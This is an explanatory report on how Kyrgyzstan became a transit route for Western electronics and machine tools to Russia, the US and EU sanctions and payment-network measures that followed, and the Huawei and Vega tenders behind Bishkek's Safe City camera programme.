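# Kyrgyzstan: chip re-exports to Russia, Safe City surveillance and digital plans

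## How did Kyrgyzstan become a route for chips to Russia?

Kyrgyzstan is a landlocked Central Asian republic of about 7.2 million people, with its capital at Bishkek. It depends heavily on Russia, though the two countries share no border. In 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, migrant workers sent home money equal to more than 30% of Kyrgyz GDP, according to Moiseienko's article for a Ukrainian outlet, *Kyrgyzstan’s Economic Boom Runs on Helping Aggressor State Russia Skirt Sanctions*. The Open Dialogue Foundation, an advocacy group, put Russia's share of Kyrgyz foreign trade that year at 27.4%, second only to China's. Kyrgyzstan also belongs to the Eurasian Economic Union (EAEU), a customs union with Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Armenia that has no customs borders between its members. Since 2022, that membership has made Kyrgyzstan a route for Western electronics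 to reach Russia despite sanctions.

The government that presides over this trade came to power shortly before the war, after protests over a corrupt parliamentary election brought down President Sooronbay Jeenbekov in October 2020. Sadyr Japarov and his ally Kamchybek Tashiev took over, and from early 2021 they rewrote the constitution and concentrated power in the presidency. Tashiev ran the security service, the State Committee for National Security (GKNB). Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Country Report Kyrgyzstan* (2026), which covers events up to January 2025, describes the GKNB as the most powerful office in the country and says it searched and fined businesses, arrested tax officials and helped push deputies out of parliament. The GKNB also broke up the network of Raimbek Matraimov, a notorious smuggling baron. A state with that capacity could presumably also find a few dozen electronics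 traders, although the report does not connect the GKNB with the chip trade.

### Listed goods

Re-export means selling imported goods abroad with little or no processing. It is an ordinary business, and Kyrgyz bazaars have depended on it for decades. The problem since 2022 has been the re-export of dual-use goods, such as microchips and machine tools, which have both civilian and military uses.

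The Common High Priority List, shared by the EU, the US, the UK and Japan, identifies the goods Russia most needs for its weapons. The European Commission's *List of Common High Priority Items* (2024) has 50 entries, each a six-digit code from the Harmonised System, which customs services use worldwide to classify goods. Integrated circuits make up the top tier: 8542.31 for processors and controllers, 8542.32 for memories, 8542.33 for amplifiers and 8542.39 for the rest. Computers are in a lower tier, under 8471.50 (processing units) and 8471.80 (certain other units of data-processing machines). The remaining codes include capacitors, network equipment, ball bearings, telescopic sights and computer-controlled lathes.

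### The path of a consignment

A manufacturer sells chips to a distributor, and a trading company with a Bishkek address buys them later in the supply chain. The export papers name Kyrgyzstan as the destination. The Kyrgyz company then sells the chips to a Russian company, with no customs post between them. Exporting most goods to Kyrgyzstan was lawful. Arūnas Adomėnas, an adviser at the Lithuanian customs service, told Lithuania's public broadcaster LRT (2024) that the EU did not prohibit such shipments to Central Asia, and that nobody controlled where the goods went once they were in circulation there.

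Schreck, Kasymbekov and colleagues (2023), in *Kyrgyz, Kazakh companies send Western tech to firms linked to Kremlin*, traced shipments of this kind for the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), using commercial customs databases, company registers, Russian procurement records and a Ukrainian intelligence list of parts recovered from Russian weapons. In one case, a businessman who has run a paintball club founded RM Design and Development in Bishkek's Free Economic Zone in March 2022, less than a month after the invasion. In May the company shipped AD822-series amplifiers, made by Analog Devices of Massachusetts, to Mikropribor, an equally new firm in the Russian arms-making city of Izhevsk. Mikropribor's director, a karate coach, has worked for the Izhevsk Radio Plant, which supplies the Russian military. Over the year RM Design and Development sent Mikropribor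 more than 300 shipments of goods that the US government rates as high priority.

Ukraine had recovered an amplifier of the same series from an Aqueduct tactical radio in a Russian armoured vehicle. Only the type of part matches, and RFE/RL could not establish whether any chip from the May shipment went into a weapon, because Russia does not publish its military procurement. Still, two companies founded within weeks of the invasion traded hundreds of consignments of weapons-grade parts with each other, which is hard to explain as ordinary commerce.

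Often the goods never enter Kyrgyzstan. A logistics man in Bishkek who gave his name as Andrei, and who did not know he was talking to a reporter, explained the arrangement to RFE/RL. The Russian customer pays a company in Bishkek, which pays for the goods and the freight. American goods land at the Lithuanian port of Klaipeda, cross Lithuania by land and go to a warehouse in Russia, where the customer collects them. "On paper, it all goes through Bishkek," he said. This is easy because overland freight from the Baltic to Central Asia normally crosses Russia, so the driver only has to stop early. A Kazakh trader said that carrying the goods all the way to Central Asia would cost too much. The director of Latvia's customs board told RFE/RL that his officers check the product description and the stated destination, and can do little if both are in order.

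The best records of such a diversion come from the Kazakh half of the investigation. In August 2022 a Latvian cargo company sent more than 250 shipments to ITC, a large Russian electronics supplier, "at the request of" ITC's affiliate in Almaty. At least 71 of them contained goods then under EU export control. The customs records gave no indication that the goods had entered Kazakhstan before ITC received them.

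In the summer of 2023, Lithuania tried to close its part of the route with a national ban on carrying certain dual-use goods overland to countries outside the EU. Pozirk's *Vilnius cracks down on transport company suspected of sanctions evasion*, citing the customs service's announcement, reports that on 10 April 2025 officers searched a Vilnius transport company and seized money, weapons and two truckloads of possibly sanctioned goods worth about €1.5 million. It says the goods were to enter Russia through Central Asia. LRT's *Lithuanian logistics co raided over suspected sanctions violations* (2025) names the company as Cargokodas, a firm of 11 people with sales of €15.6 million in 2023. The Odessa Journal, a weaker source, adds that the goods went "primarily" to Kyrgyzstan.

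A Cargokodas shareholder, Darius Mikutavičius, disputed much of this. He said that the goods belonged to customers who had stored them in an ordinary commercial warehouse without saying where they were going, that the cash was family savings, and that he held permits for the guns, which the authorities had returned. The case was a criminal investigation, and these accounts report no conviction. Trade records give the suspicion some support. The sanctions-data company Kharon found that Cargokodas had handled shipments of computer chips and metalworking machine parts to Russia after both were on the high-priority list. One recipient was Vektor, a Russian firm that lists the Kalashnikov arms concern among its clients. Kharon does not say which countries those shipments passed through, so they do not by themselves prove that goods went through Kyrgyzstan.

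### The trade figures

Total trade rose steeply after the invasion. The official Kyrgyz figures come from the National Statistics Committee's *Export of goods with the EAEU countries (million US dollars)*, and the EU figures come from Moiseienko, who credits them to the European Commission.

| All goods | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyrgyz exports to Russia, $ million | 257.3 | 393.3 | 1,069.7 | 823.7 | 1,151.7 | National Statistics Committee of the Kyrgyz Republic |
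| EU exports to Kyrgyzstan, € million | n/a | 230 | 1,200 | n/a | almost 2,800 | Moiseienko |

The export figures are not exact. Trading Economics' *Kyrgyzstan Exports to Russia* (2026), which republishes data from the UN's Comtrade database, puts exports at $976 million for 2024, about $176 million below the national series.

Very little of this trade is in chips. In 2022, Kyrgyzstan's largest exports to Russia were scrap copper, cotton yarn and rubberised knitted fabric, according to the trade-data site OEC. In 2024, footwear led at $173 million, while all electrical and electronic equipment together came to $43 million. Exports of integrated circuits to Russia grew by $653,000 between 2021 and 2022, according to OEC. Trading Economics' *Kyrgyzstan Exports of electrical, electronic equipment to Russia* (2026) lists them at $2.04 million in 2025. The 2025 figure may be too low, because the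 total for all goods in the same data is only about half the 2024 total, which suggests incomplete reporting.

Even so, the recorded chip trade is tiny compared with what Russia used to buy. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) estimate in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a quarterly study from the KSE Institute in Kyiv, that the Netherlands alone supplied Russia with about $20 million of top-tier circuits a month in 2021. A year of recorded Kyrgyz chip exports is worth about three days of those Dutch shipments.

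Growth was sharpest for the listed goods as a whole. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2026/508* (2026) reports that in the first ten months of 2025, Kyrgyz imports of these goods from the EU were almost 800% above the pre-war level (nearly nine times as high), and Kyrgyz exports of them to Russia were 1,200% above it (thirteen times as high). The decision gives no monetary values for these increases, and the two products it singles out, machining centres and network equipment, are not chips.

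Percentages like these mislead easily when the starting point is close to zero, and category names can mislead too. *EU Anti-Circumvention Sanctions Spark Policy Change in Kyrgyzstan* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, cites a 41,105% rise in one year in exports of "nuclear reactors and related items". Kyrgyzstan is almost certainly not shipping reactors. Chapter 84 of the customs nomenclature has nuclear reactors in its title but covers machinery in general, including lathes and computers.

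The Kyrgyz route matters less to Russia than its fame suggests. In the second edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) find that China now supplies about 75% of Russia's reported imports of listed goods, and that Hong Kong has replaced the West as a source of processors and other circuits. They see "little evidence" that Western countries have diverted their former sales to Russia through the customs union at scale, and where they do suspect diversion inside the union, Kazakhstan is the most common destination. Researchers at the Ifo Institute in Munich rank Turkey first among the transit countries for European military goods, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU imposes “anti-circumvention” sanctions on Kyrgyzstan for assisting Russia*. Kyrgyzstan looks like a minor route, but it can still matter a good deal for a particular part that a weapons factory cannot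 get from a Chinese supplier, and aggregate statistics are poorly suited to finding such parts.

### What the figures miss

Goods that leave the EU for Kyrgyzstan but never get past Russia still count as EU exports to Kyrgyzstan. Whether they appear in Kyrgyz records depends on what paperwork the Bishkek company files. Comparing EU and Kyrgyz records can therefore indicate that goods were diverted, but not how much.

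Trade inside the union is even harder to track. GlobalSource Partners' *Kyrgyzstan has yet to convincingly rein in opaque trade flows* points out that goods moving between members need no customs declaration, so large re-exports to Russia are missing from the trade statistics. They show up only indirectly, by inflating "errors and omissions" in the Kyrgyz balance of payments, the entry statisticians use to make the accounts add up. Records of trade with China also differ widely. For 2025, the Kyrgyz statistics office recorded $4.8 billion in trade from China, while Beijing recorded nearly $22 billion in exports to Kyrgyzstan. According to a Foreign Policy Research Institute report quoted by Kharon, both figures are wrong and the true value is somewhere between them. The figures cover all goods, so the gap between them can't be used to estimate the trade in chips.

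Russia stopped publishing detailed customs data after the invasion, so Risinger and colleagues have to rely on what its trading partners report. Those partners have reason to hide sales that might bring sanctions on them, and the researchers say their method undercounts evasion. The undercount weakens their reassuring finding about the customs union, but it is probably too small to bring Kyrgyzstan's role close to China's.

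Some of the trade serves people in Kyrgyzstan. The country imported $10.9 million worth of integrated circuits in 2022, far more than it recorded selling to Russia, and its economy, which grew by 9% in 2024, needs routers and computers. The EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, rejected this explanation for the goods that worry him. Вислоцкий's *The EU named the types of goods whose potential re-export to Russia* reports that O'Sullivan listed 80 product codes at a briefing in Bishkek in February 2026, 50 for goods documented on the battlefield and 30 for materials that Russian arms factories need. According to the EU side, Kyrgyz industry does not use these products, and they go straight on to Russia.

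For a few goods, the lack of domestic demand is very strong evidence of re-export. The Cipher Brief mentions European maritime navigation equipment, which a landlocked country has little reason to buy. RFE/RL found that Kyrgyz firms neither imported nor exported any parts for aircraft, helicopters or drones in 2021, but in 2022 they imported $3.5 million worth, mostly from the United States, and sent $1.5 million worth to Russia. The evidence is weaker for routers and general-purpose chips, since almost any economy uses them.

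### Bishkek's answer

The Kyrgyz government has denied helping Russia evade sanctions. In 2023 its embassy in Washington told the Washington Post that the authorities were committed to international norms and to fighting smuggling, and attributed the growth in trade with Russia to better electronic tracking of goods, according to Mind.ua's *US imposes sanctions on Kyrgyzstan for schemes to circumvent anti-russian restrictions*. This explanation has some merit, since Bertelsmann Stiftung also credits the government with much better customs administration, which makes recorded trade larger. But Kyrgyz record-keeping cannot explain why the EU's exports to Kyrgyzstan grew fivefold in one year, or why companies were set up within weeks of the invasion to sell chips to Izhevsk.

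President Japarov was more conciliatory in June 2023, telling an EU–Central Asia summit that he understood European concerns about "a certain group of goods" and was ready to keep talking. Other officials called the accusations "politicizing the economy", according to FDD. In early 2026 the first deputy prime minister, Daniyar Amangeldiev, complained that Europe was beating the small to frighten the big. He had a point about proportion, since much more passes through China and Turkey. But his complaint does not address the EU's charge, in its April 2026 decision, that Bishkek had neither adopted nor enforced adequate controls despite repeated requests. Western governments had by then sanctioned Kyrgyz firms and banks, and in May Bishkek blocked 50 companies.

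The trade had not faded on its own before that. A 2026 report by the Center for Global Civic and Political Strategies, a Washington group, found that flows of "some" listed goods from Kyrgyzstan to Russia rose in 2025. Eurasianet's *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions-busting* (2026) contrasts this with a sharp fall in Kazakhstan's exports of listed goods over the previous two years, after a rise of more than 400% in 2022. But the same report found that flows of some listed goods from Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan rose as well, which weakens the contrast. Kazakhstan's decline is also difficult to check because, when Risinger and colleagues published in April 2026, the country's latest detailed figures in the UN database were for February 2024.

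### AI chips

The chips documented on the Kyrgyz route are ordinary amplifiers and other small integrated circuits of the kind used in radios, sights and missiles. They travel with network equipment and machine-tool parts. None of the documented cases involves an AI accelerator, a processor that trains and runs large AI models, or a server built around one.

Smuggling of AI chips is well documented elsewhere. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes several American prosecutions in which front companies allegedly bought Nvidia processors for customers in China, using Thailand and Malaysia as cover. The chips she describes going to Russia are everyday microcontrollers. A sanctions lawyer she spoke to named Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and the Maldives as transit countries.

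Customs codes cannot show whether these chips were advanced, because 8542.31 covers both cheap washing machine controllers and top data-centre processors. Prices help a little. In one of Gerut's cases, the alleged smugglers ordered 750 servers, most of them with export-controlled chips, for $170 million, or about $227,000 each. All the integrated circuits that Kyrgyzstan recorded selling to Russia in 2025 were worth about as much as nine of those servers. More chips could have gone through unrecorded trade or inside complete computers, which have separate codes. In 2022, at least, the surge in computer exports to Russia was from Kazakhstan, where they rose from almost nothing to nearly $300 million in a year. RFE/RL does not say what kind of computers they were.

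## How have the US and the EU responded, and has it worked?

Western governments first targeted individual Kyrgyz firms, then banks, and in April 2026 the country as a whole. These measures affect their targets in quite different ways, though news reports call them all "sanctions".

When the US Treasury lists a company, it freezes any property the company has in the United States or that an American holds for it, and forbids Americans to deal with the company. The ban also covers payments that only pass through the United States. The same restrictions apply automatically to any business in which listed persons own half or more. The Treasury set out these terms in *Treasury Sanctions Impede Russian Access to Battlefield Supplies and Target Revenue Generators*, its July 2023 press release announcing four Kyrgyz listings.

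The EU can freeze assets too, but it has a milder list for companies that help Russia's arms industry. That list does not freeze a firm's assets, as The Times of Central Asia's *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package* (2026) points out. EU exporters may sell listed firms sensitive goods only in narrowly defined circumstances, and face limits on related technical and financial services.

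An EU transaction ban on a bank forbids anyone under EU jurisdiction to do business with it. Akchabar, a Kyrgyz financial news site, expected such a ban to disrupt settlements with European companies, some euro transactions and the bank's relations with correspondent banks, the foreign banks that make payments abroad on its behalf. These disruptions can affect all the bank's customers, including those who have never sold chips.

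An export ban on specific goods binds EU exporters whoever the Kyrgyz buyer is, so a trader can't get around it by registering a new company. It also cuts off legitimate buyers.

### The 2023 listings

| Kyrgyz firm | Founded | Shipped to Russia | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM Design and Development | March 2022 | Semiconductor devices, integrated circuits, capacitors | Basis Trade Prosoft, Radiotekhsnab, Region-Prof |
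| Progress Lider | March 2022 | Numerous shipments, contents not specified | Siaisi (CIC), a dealer in electronics and computers |
| GTME Tekhnologii | June 2022 | Tantalum capacitors, integrated circuits | Mainly Technologies Systems and Complexes |
| Cargoline | March 2022 | Foreign-made aviation equipment worth millions of dollars | Buyers including airlines under US export controls |

All four firms in Treasury's release were founded after the war began. The Kyrgyz seller Progress Lider was barely separate from its Russian customer, because Tatyana Ivanova, a Russian national, owned and ran both. Treasury also listed her and the Russian electronics companies in the table.

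Treasury listed RM Design and Development for operating in Russia's electronics sector, although the company's address was in Bishkek, and Progress Lider for materially supporting CIC. Neither ground required Treasury to prove that any part had been put to military use, which is much harder and which RFE/RL's reporters had been unable to do. Even so, the firms had traded for 13 to 16 months before Treasury listed them.

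On 20 July 2023, Kyrgyzstan denied helping Moscow evade sanctions but admitted that private companies might be involved, RFE/RL reported. In December the US sanctioned another Kyrgyz company, Weitmann Handeln Allianz, which arranged supply, freight and customs clearance for foreign clients. AKIpress' *U.S. Treasury imposes sanctions on Kyrgyzstan- and Tajikistan-based entities* (2023) reports that Weitmann had sent Russia hundreds of shipments of disk storage and "automatic data processing machines", the customs term for computers.

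### Paying the supplier

Sanctions on Russian banks also make it difficult for Russian importers to pay for the goods. A Moscow company called A7 sells a way around this. *A7 Abroad* (2025), an investigation by the Centre for Information Resilience, a British research group, found that early company records listed Ilan Shor as owning 51% of A7 and Promsvyazbank, a state bank that serves the Russian military industry, as owning 49%. Shor is a former banker whom a Moldovan court sentenced to 15 years for his part in a billion-dollar bank fraud. The researchers suspect that Promsvyazbank chose him for his experience of moving large sums illegally.

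Two accounts, from the legal-affairs site Lawfare and from Moldova Live's *Ilan Shor has created a network of companies in Kyrgyzstan*, fit together into one procedure. Take a Russian company that wants electronics from China:

1. The importer signs a contract with A7 or one of its subsidiaries and pays it in roubles, inside Russia, for the goods plus a fee.
2. A7 passes a bill of exchange (a written promise to pay) to a "subagent", a shell company abroad, for instance in Kyrgyzstan.
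3. The subagent pays the Chinese supplier in dollars or yuan, and the supplier confirms receipt.
4. A7 settles the bill in roubles through Promsvyazbank.

The supplier's bank sees an ordinary transfer from a Kyrgyz company. No Russian bank has paid a Chinese one, and a contract covers every step.

The subagent still needs a supply of foreign currency, which a cryptocurrency can help provide. In early 2025 A7 and Promsvyazbank launched A7A5 in Kyrgyzstan, a stablecoin (a token with a fixed value) worth one rouble. The Centre for Information Resilience's *A7A5* describes it as "ostensibly" backed by rouble deposits at Promsvyazbank. Someone with roubles can buy the token and trade it on an exchange without a bank transfer out of Russia. The token's issuer, Old Vector, dates from December 2024. bne IntelliNews' *Cryptocurrency A7A5 powers a major sanctions evasion scheme* gives its registered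 address as a residential building on the edge of Bishkek, shared with numerous shell companies.

Kyrgyzstan is only one part of A7's payment network. The Centre for Information Resilience identified at least ten shell companies that very probably belong to the network, and all but two were registered, or claimed to be, in the United Arab Emirates. The researchers regard shell companies and promissory notes as A7's main method and the token as another. Kyrgyzstan provided the token's legal base, an exchange that traded it and some willing banks. According to *NYT*, Radio Azattyk's summary of a New York Times investigation, the newspaper reported in September 2026 that A7 had also forged trade documents and laundered money through front firms and cryptocurrency, partly via Kyrgyzstan.

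A7 claimed to have moved more than $86 billion in less than a year, with 78% of its transactions going through Chinese jurisdictions. Its deputy head later said it handled about 19% of Russian companies' foreign trade transactions, the Financial Times reported, and Bulin's *To help Russia circumvent sanctions* repeats the figure. A7 is looking for customers and has reason to exaggerate, so these numbers are probably best treated as upper limits.

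Official Kyrgyz data also show a boom in virtual-currency transactions, which exceeded $31 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 figure and far above the country's GDP, according to *The boom in virtual assets in Kyrgyzstan*, an analysis by the Warsaw think tank OSW. The comparison with GDP is somewhat misleading, because turnover counts the same money each time it changes hands. But OSW finds that up to 90% of the transactions convert ordinary currencies, including the rouble, into tokens, and that most of the roughly 100 licensed crypto firms work as exchange offices, so the sector appears to be much more a route for payments than a technology industry.

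### Sanctions on the payment route

Britain sanctioned A7 in May 2025 and the EU followed in July. On 14 August the US sanctioned A7 and two of its subsidiaries, along with Old Vector and Grinex, an exchange that traded the token. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such measures, reports that police from several countries seized the infrastructure of the Russian crypto exchange Garantex in March 2025, and that Garantex then moved its operations and customers' money to Grinex.

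Six days after the American action, Britain listed Grinex, Old Vector, the Kyrgyz company Tengricoin and Capital Bank of Central Asia, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The EU's 19th sanctions package, in October, added two more Kyrgyz banks, Tolubay and Eurasian Savings Bank. The transaction ban began on 12 November 2025, according to Fergana News' *EU’s 19th Sanctions Package Includes Banks from Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan*. The EU banned transactions in A7A5 itself from 25 November, and by the following spring, as Interfax (2026) noted, it had also listed Old Vector and Grinex.

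The EU's 20th sanctions package, adopted on 23 April 2026, cut off Keremet Bank and Capital Bank of Central Asia from 14 May. Losing Keremet was awkward for Bishkek because the state owns the bank and, according to OSW, a 2025 reform had given it the exclusive right to trade in roubles. The package also listed Tengricoin.

By then the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments adopt sanctions, had largely stopped naming crypto firms one at a time. In *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026), it banned dealings with every crypto provider established in Russia, conceding in the recitals that listing more exchanges would probably lead people to set up new ones. Three months later, in *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2026), it observed that Russian banks and other users had turned to platforms in third countries.

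### A ban for a whole country

The EU created its anti-circumvention tool in June 2023 but did not use it for almost three years. The tool lets the EU ban exports of sensitive goods to a third country that passes them on to Russia, but only as an "exceptional, last-resort" measure. The EU must first have tried sanctions on individual firms and talks with the country's government, and the evasion must clearly have continued. Freedom for Eurasia's *SCAP and FFE call on the EU to ban exports* (2026), a campaigners' statement, quotes the text of the tool.

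The EU used it for the first time in the 20th package, against Kyrgyzstan. Hungary's government had been blocking the package, and the EU could adopt it only after Viktor Orbán lost the election in mid-April, bne IntelliNews reported. President Japarov was in Moscow to see Vladimir Putin on the day the EU announced the package.

The European External Action Service's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* describes the ban as covering "any computer numerical control machine and radios". The law is both narrower and broader than that. Council of the European Union regulation 2026/506 bans two customs codes:

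- **8457 10**, machining centres for working metal. These are one kind of computer-controlled machine tool, which arms factories use for high-precision metal parts. Computer-controlled lathes have a different code, and the ban leaves them out.
- **8517 62**, machines that receive, convert and transmit voice, images or data. Military radios and drone links use such equipment, but the code also takes in the switches and routers of any office network.

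The Council justified the ban by citing the steep rise since before the war in Kyrgyz trade in high-priority goods as a whole. It published no separate figures for the two banned products, which weakens its case. For machine tools, there is some evidence from another source. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, had repeatedly reported that European equipment, including machines for defence production, reached Russia through Kyrgyzstan (*EU bans sale of CNC machines to Kyrgyzstan*).

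Chips are not on the list, and the Council did not explain why. The most likely reason is that a ban would stop very little trade. It would cover only exports from the EU, while Russia now relies mainly on China, and the recorded Kyrgyz chip trade is tiny. Chips are also harder to trace than machining centres, which are big, expensive and made by only a few manufacturers. A bag of amplifiers can go through several distributors before anyone asks where it is going.

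Freedom for Eurasia and its partner organisation object to the omission. They say customs data show integrated circuits, lasers and turbojet parts still reaching Russia's arms industry through Kyrgyzstan, and they want the ban to cover every high-priority item without a proven domestic market there. Their statement gives no quantities, but the low recorded value of the chip trade doesn't settle the question either.

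In July 2026 the EU again targeted individual companies. Its 21st package added three Bishkek companies, Nova Proekt, Rama Group and Shisan, to the export-control list, so EU exporters may no longer freely sell them sensitive electronics, including chips. They were among 51 firms listed for supporting Russia's arms industry. The European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) lists 14 of these in China, four in Turkey and three in Kyrgyzstan.

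The package also banned transactions with EcoIslamicBank from 13 August because of its link to SPFS, the messaging system Russia built as a substitute for SWIFT. Fourteen crypto platforms in Kyrgyzstan and five other countries were also placed under a transaction ban. The EU also created a crypto version of its anti-circumvention tool, which lets it ban dealings with all of a chosen country's crypto providers. The European External Action Service's *21st package of sanctions* calls the new tool "a strong deterrent". Kyrgyzstan seems an obvious candidate for such a ban.

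### Closures and complaints in Bishkek

In May 2026, within weeks of the export ban, the Kyrgyz authorities ordered 50 companies to stop operating because state agencies considered them a sanctions risk. They ordered 19 more to close in August. By 20 October, according to official figures, 52 firms had closed, 57 were in liquidation and more than 240 accounts at state banks had been shut. The closed and liquidating firms total 109, compared with 69 in the two orders, so either the campaign spread or some firms were counted in both categories.

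Outsiders can't check how much of the chip trade this removed. The government did not disclose the names, owners or sectors of the first 50 firms, according to The Times of Central Asia. Without names, outsiders can't tell whether the firms had been shipping listed goods or were already dormant, or whether their owners have since registered new firms. The tax service's new powers were due to apply only from 5 December 2026, too late to have affected any trade figures so far.

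The timing does suggest that pressure on the whole country pushed Bishkek to do more than sanctions on individual firms had. After the 19th package, in October 2025, the foreign ministry complained of "one-sided sanctions pressure" and invited Brussels to start an independent audit, Reuters reported. It announced no closures on a similar scale. In April 2026 it again expressed regret, according to *Kyrgyzstan responds to EU sanctions against Kyrgyz companies* (Janob, 2026), but this time the closures followed.

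Kyrgyzstan objects that Europe is punishing it for lawful trade, because goods move freely inside the customs union and EU sanctions are not Kyrgyz law. Japarov told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the "baseless" sanctions interfered in Kyrgyzstan's internal affairs, and he has repeatedly pointed out that Europe and the United States still trade with Russia. First deputy prime minister Amangeldiev threatened to challenge a country-wide measure in court.

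The EU's envoy, David O'Sullivan, replied in Bishkek that the EU did not want to interfere with "perfectly legitimate trade and economic relations with Russia", and that giving up the transit of a few goods would not hurt the economy. The EU seems to be right on the legal point, because the export ban restricts what European companies may sell, and Kyrgyzstan has no obvious right to buy their machine tools.

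Kyrgyzstan has a stronger case on fairness, since Turkey, the leading transit country in the Ifo Institute's ranking, faces no such ban. The promise of no economic harm is also doubtful for routers. Akchabar reported that the economist Iskender Sharsheev had warned before the decision that the tool could disrupt domestic production as well as re-exports.

### Effects on the trade

In the first ten months of 2025, more than two years after Treasury's action, Kyrgyz exports of the high-priority goods to Russia were still thirteen times the pre-war level. Listing firms did not stop the trade, but it may have slowed it. The Council did not publish figures for the years in between, so the peak could have been higher. Kyrgyz exports of all goods to Russia dipped in 2023, the year of the first big American listings, and passed their 2022 level in 2024, but they are a weaker test because so little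 of that trade is in chips.

Listed firms are easy to replace. Three of the four listed in July 2023 were founded within weeks of the invasion, and whoever set them up could do it again. Listings probably make the trade slower and more expensive, because each new firm has to find suppliers and a bank. Freedom for Eurasia accepts that the indirect route may have raised Russia's costs, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

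Pressure on banks has worked better, at least outside Kyrgyzstan. In April 2026 the EU removed five foreign lenders from its transaction ban, including three Tajik banks it had added only in November. The European Commission's *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia* (2026) explains that the five had promised to stop the activities that got them listed. A promise is weak evidence of good conduct, but a bank has depositors and foreign partners to lose, and it can't quickly reopen under another name. Neither Tolubay nor Eurasian Savings Bank was among the five.

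It is too early to judge whether the export ban has worked. When they announced the July package, the Commission and the Council gave no trade figures for the months since April. The three new Kyrgyz names in that package may well have been listed for shipments made before the ban.

Once the figures are published, they should show that EU exports of machining centres to Kyrgyzstan have fallen to almost nothing. That will prove only that European exporters obeyed the law, because traders supplying Russia can declare Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan as the destination instead. A better test will be whether Russian factories receive fewer European machines by any route.

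## Who built the Safe City cameras, and how are they used?

While Kyrgyz traders were re-exporting electronics to Russia, the country was also importing surveillance technology for its own use. Safe City began in 2018 as a state programme of traffic and street cameras, used at first to catch drivers who broke the rules. In 2019 a separate police centre in Bishkek added facial recognition, software that matches a face in an image against a database of known faces. Officials now use the name Safe City for both, so their figures are hard to compare.

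### Huawei, then Vega

Prime Minister Sapar Isakov wanted facial recognition from the start. He told Bishkek officials that police would enter a suspect's photograph and the system would look for that person around the city, according to *Smart City in Kyrgyzstan. Cameras to recognize faces* by the Bishkek news agency 24.kg. In January 2018 his government signed a $60 million investment agreement with the Chinese company Huawei. 24.kg's *Government of Kyrgyzstan signs agreement on Smart City with Huawei company* reports that the project covered Bishkek, Osh and several main roads, and that Huawei had to follow Kyrgyz rules on personal data and cyber security.

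About six months later the government pulled out. It said the investors had missed a deadline and submitted a substandard feasibility study, and that the two sides disagreed on technical points that would have limited the project's later development, according to 24.kg's *Government of Kyrgyzstan withdraws from Smart City agreement*. The technical disagreement may have been about dependence on one supplier, though the government didn't say so. *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology* (2024), a study from the International Republican Institute in Washington, calls the reasons for the withdrawal "unclear". The agreement had never entered into force, so the government expected no legal or financial consequences.

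It then put the traffic cameras out to tender. Vega Radio Engineering Corporation, a Russian company with defence contracts, bid 1.125 billion som for the first lot and 1.195 billion for the second, about $33 million in all. A losing bidder, Information Systems Security, complained that Vega had not documented three years' experience with such cameras. Vega could not show its contracts openly because they came under Russia's state defence order.

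The procurement complaints commission upheld part of the complaint. It found that Vega had not proved the required $9 million of experience, and annulled the award, according to 24.kg's *Safe City at failure risk. Complaints Commission makes decision*. The state communications committee, which had run the tender, went to court, won, and then signed with Vega. 24.kg's *State Communications Committee signs agreement with Vega on Safe City project* reports the agreement but doesn't give the court's reasons. The judges may have accepted Vega's experience, or only faulted how the commission reached its decision.

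Vega finished the first stage in May 2019. That stage had 110 "complexes", units that photograph vehicles and record traffic violations: 42 in the capital, 48 fixed ones on roads in the surrounding Chui region, and 20 mobile ones.

### A fee for every paid fine

Drivers were to pay for the system through their fines. Under the terms in 24.kg's *Safe City project timeline announced*, published before the contract was final, Vega would receive 211 som for each paid fine in the first lot and 224 som in the second. From a fine of 1,000 som, it would take 211 and leave 789 for the state. To recover the price of the first lot, it needed

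1,125,000,000 ÷ 211 ≈ 5.3 million paid fines.

The second lot also comes to about 5.3 million fines. Perhaps the tender assumed a fixed number of fines and the bidders competed on the fee. If so, that number was far too high for the early years. In 2021 a deputy minister said that the cameras had recorded about 2 million violations since March 2019 and that drivers had paid 66% of the fines, according to 24.kg's *Safe City*. At the reported fees, those roughly 1.3 million paid fines would have earned Vega less than 300 million som, about an eighth of the price of the two lots.

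A contractor on these terms has a financial incentive to photograph number plates clearly and to put cameras where drivers speed. It gains nothing financially from fewer crashes, and it loses money when drivers slow down. State agencies could have had the same incentive under a draft described in 24.kg's *Safe City. Bishkek City Administration, SCNS, Interior Ministry share profit*, which would have divided the rest of each fine between city hall, the police ministry and the GKNB security service. It is unclear whether the government adopted that split. In 2021 the deputy minister said that all the money went to the budget and that the finance ministry distributed it.

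The state's own interest in fines has grown since then. Camera fines brought in 1.66 billion som in 2025, according to Akchabar's *Safe City* (2026). They brought in over 990 million in the first five months of 2026, nearly double the figure for the same months of 2025, according to Akchabar's *Revenue from ‘Safe City’ fines over five months has approached 1 billion* (2026). More cameras, better collection or worse driving could explain the rise. The government defends the programme as a road-safety measure, but its announcements about the cameras give revenue figures rather than the crash and injury figures that would be the obvious test.

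### The second stage and the detained minister

The second stage was to take traffic cameras to every region, with 266 fixed and 40 mobile units covering, among other places, 73 smaller settlements. Three companies bid:

| Bidder | Price, billion som | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen Sunwin Intelligent (China) | 2.65 | Won |
| Vega (Russia) | 4.80 | Rejected over missing certificates |
| Security of Information Systems | 5.07 | Second place |

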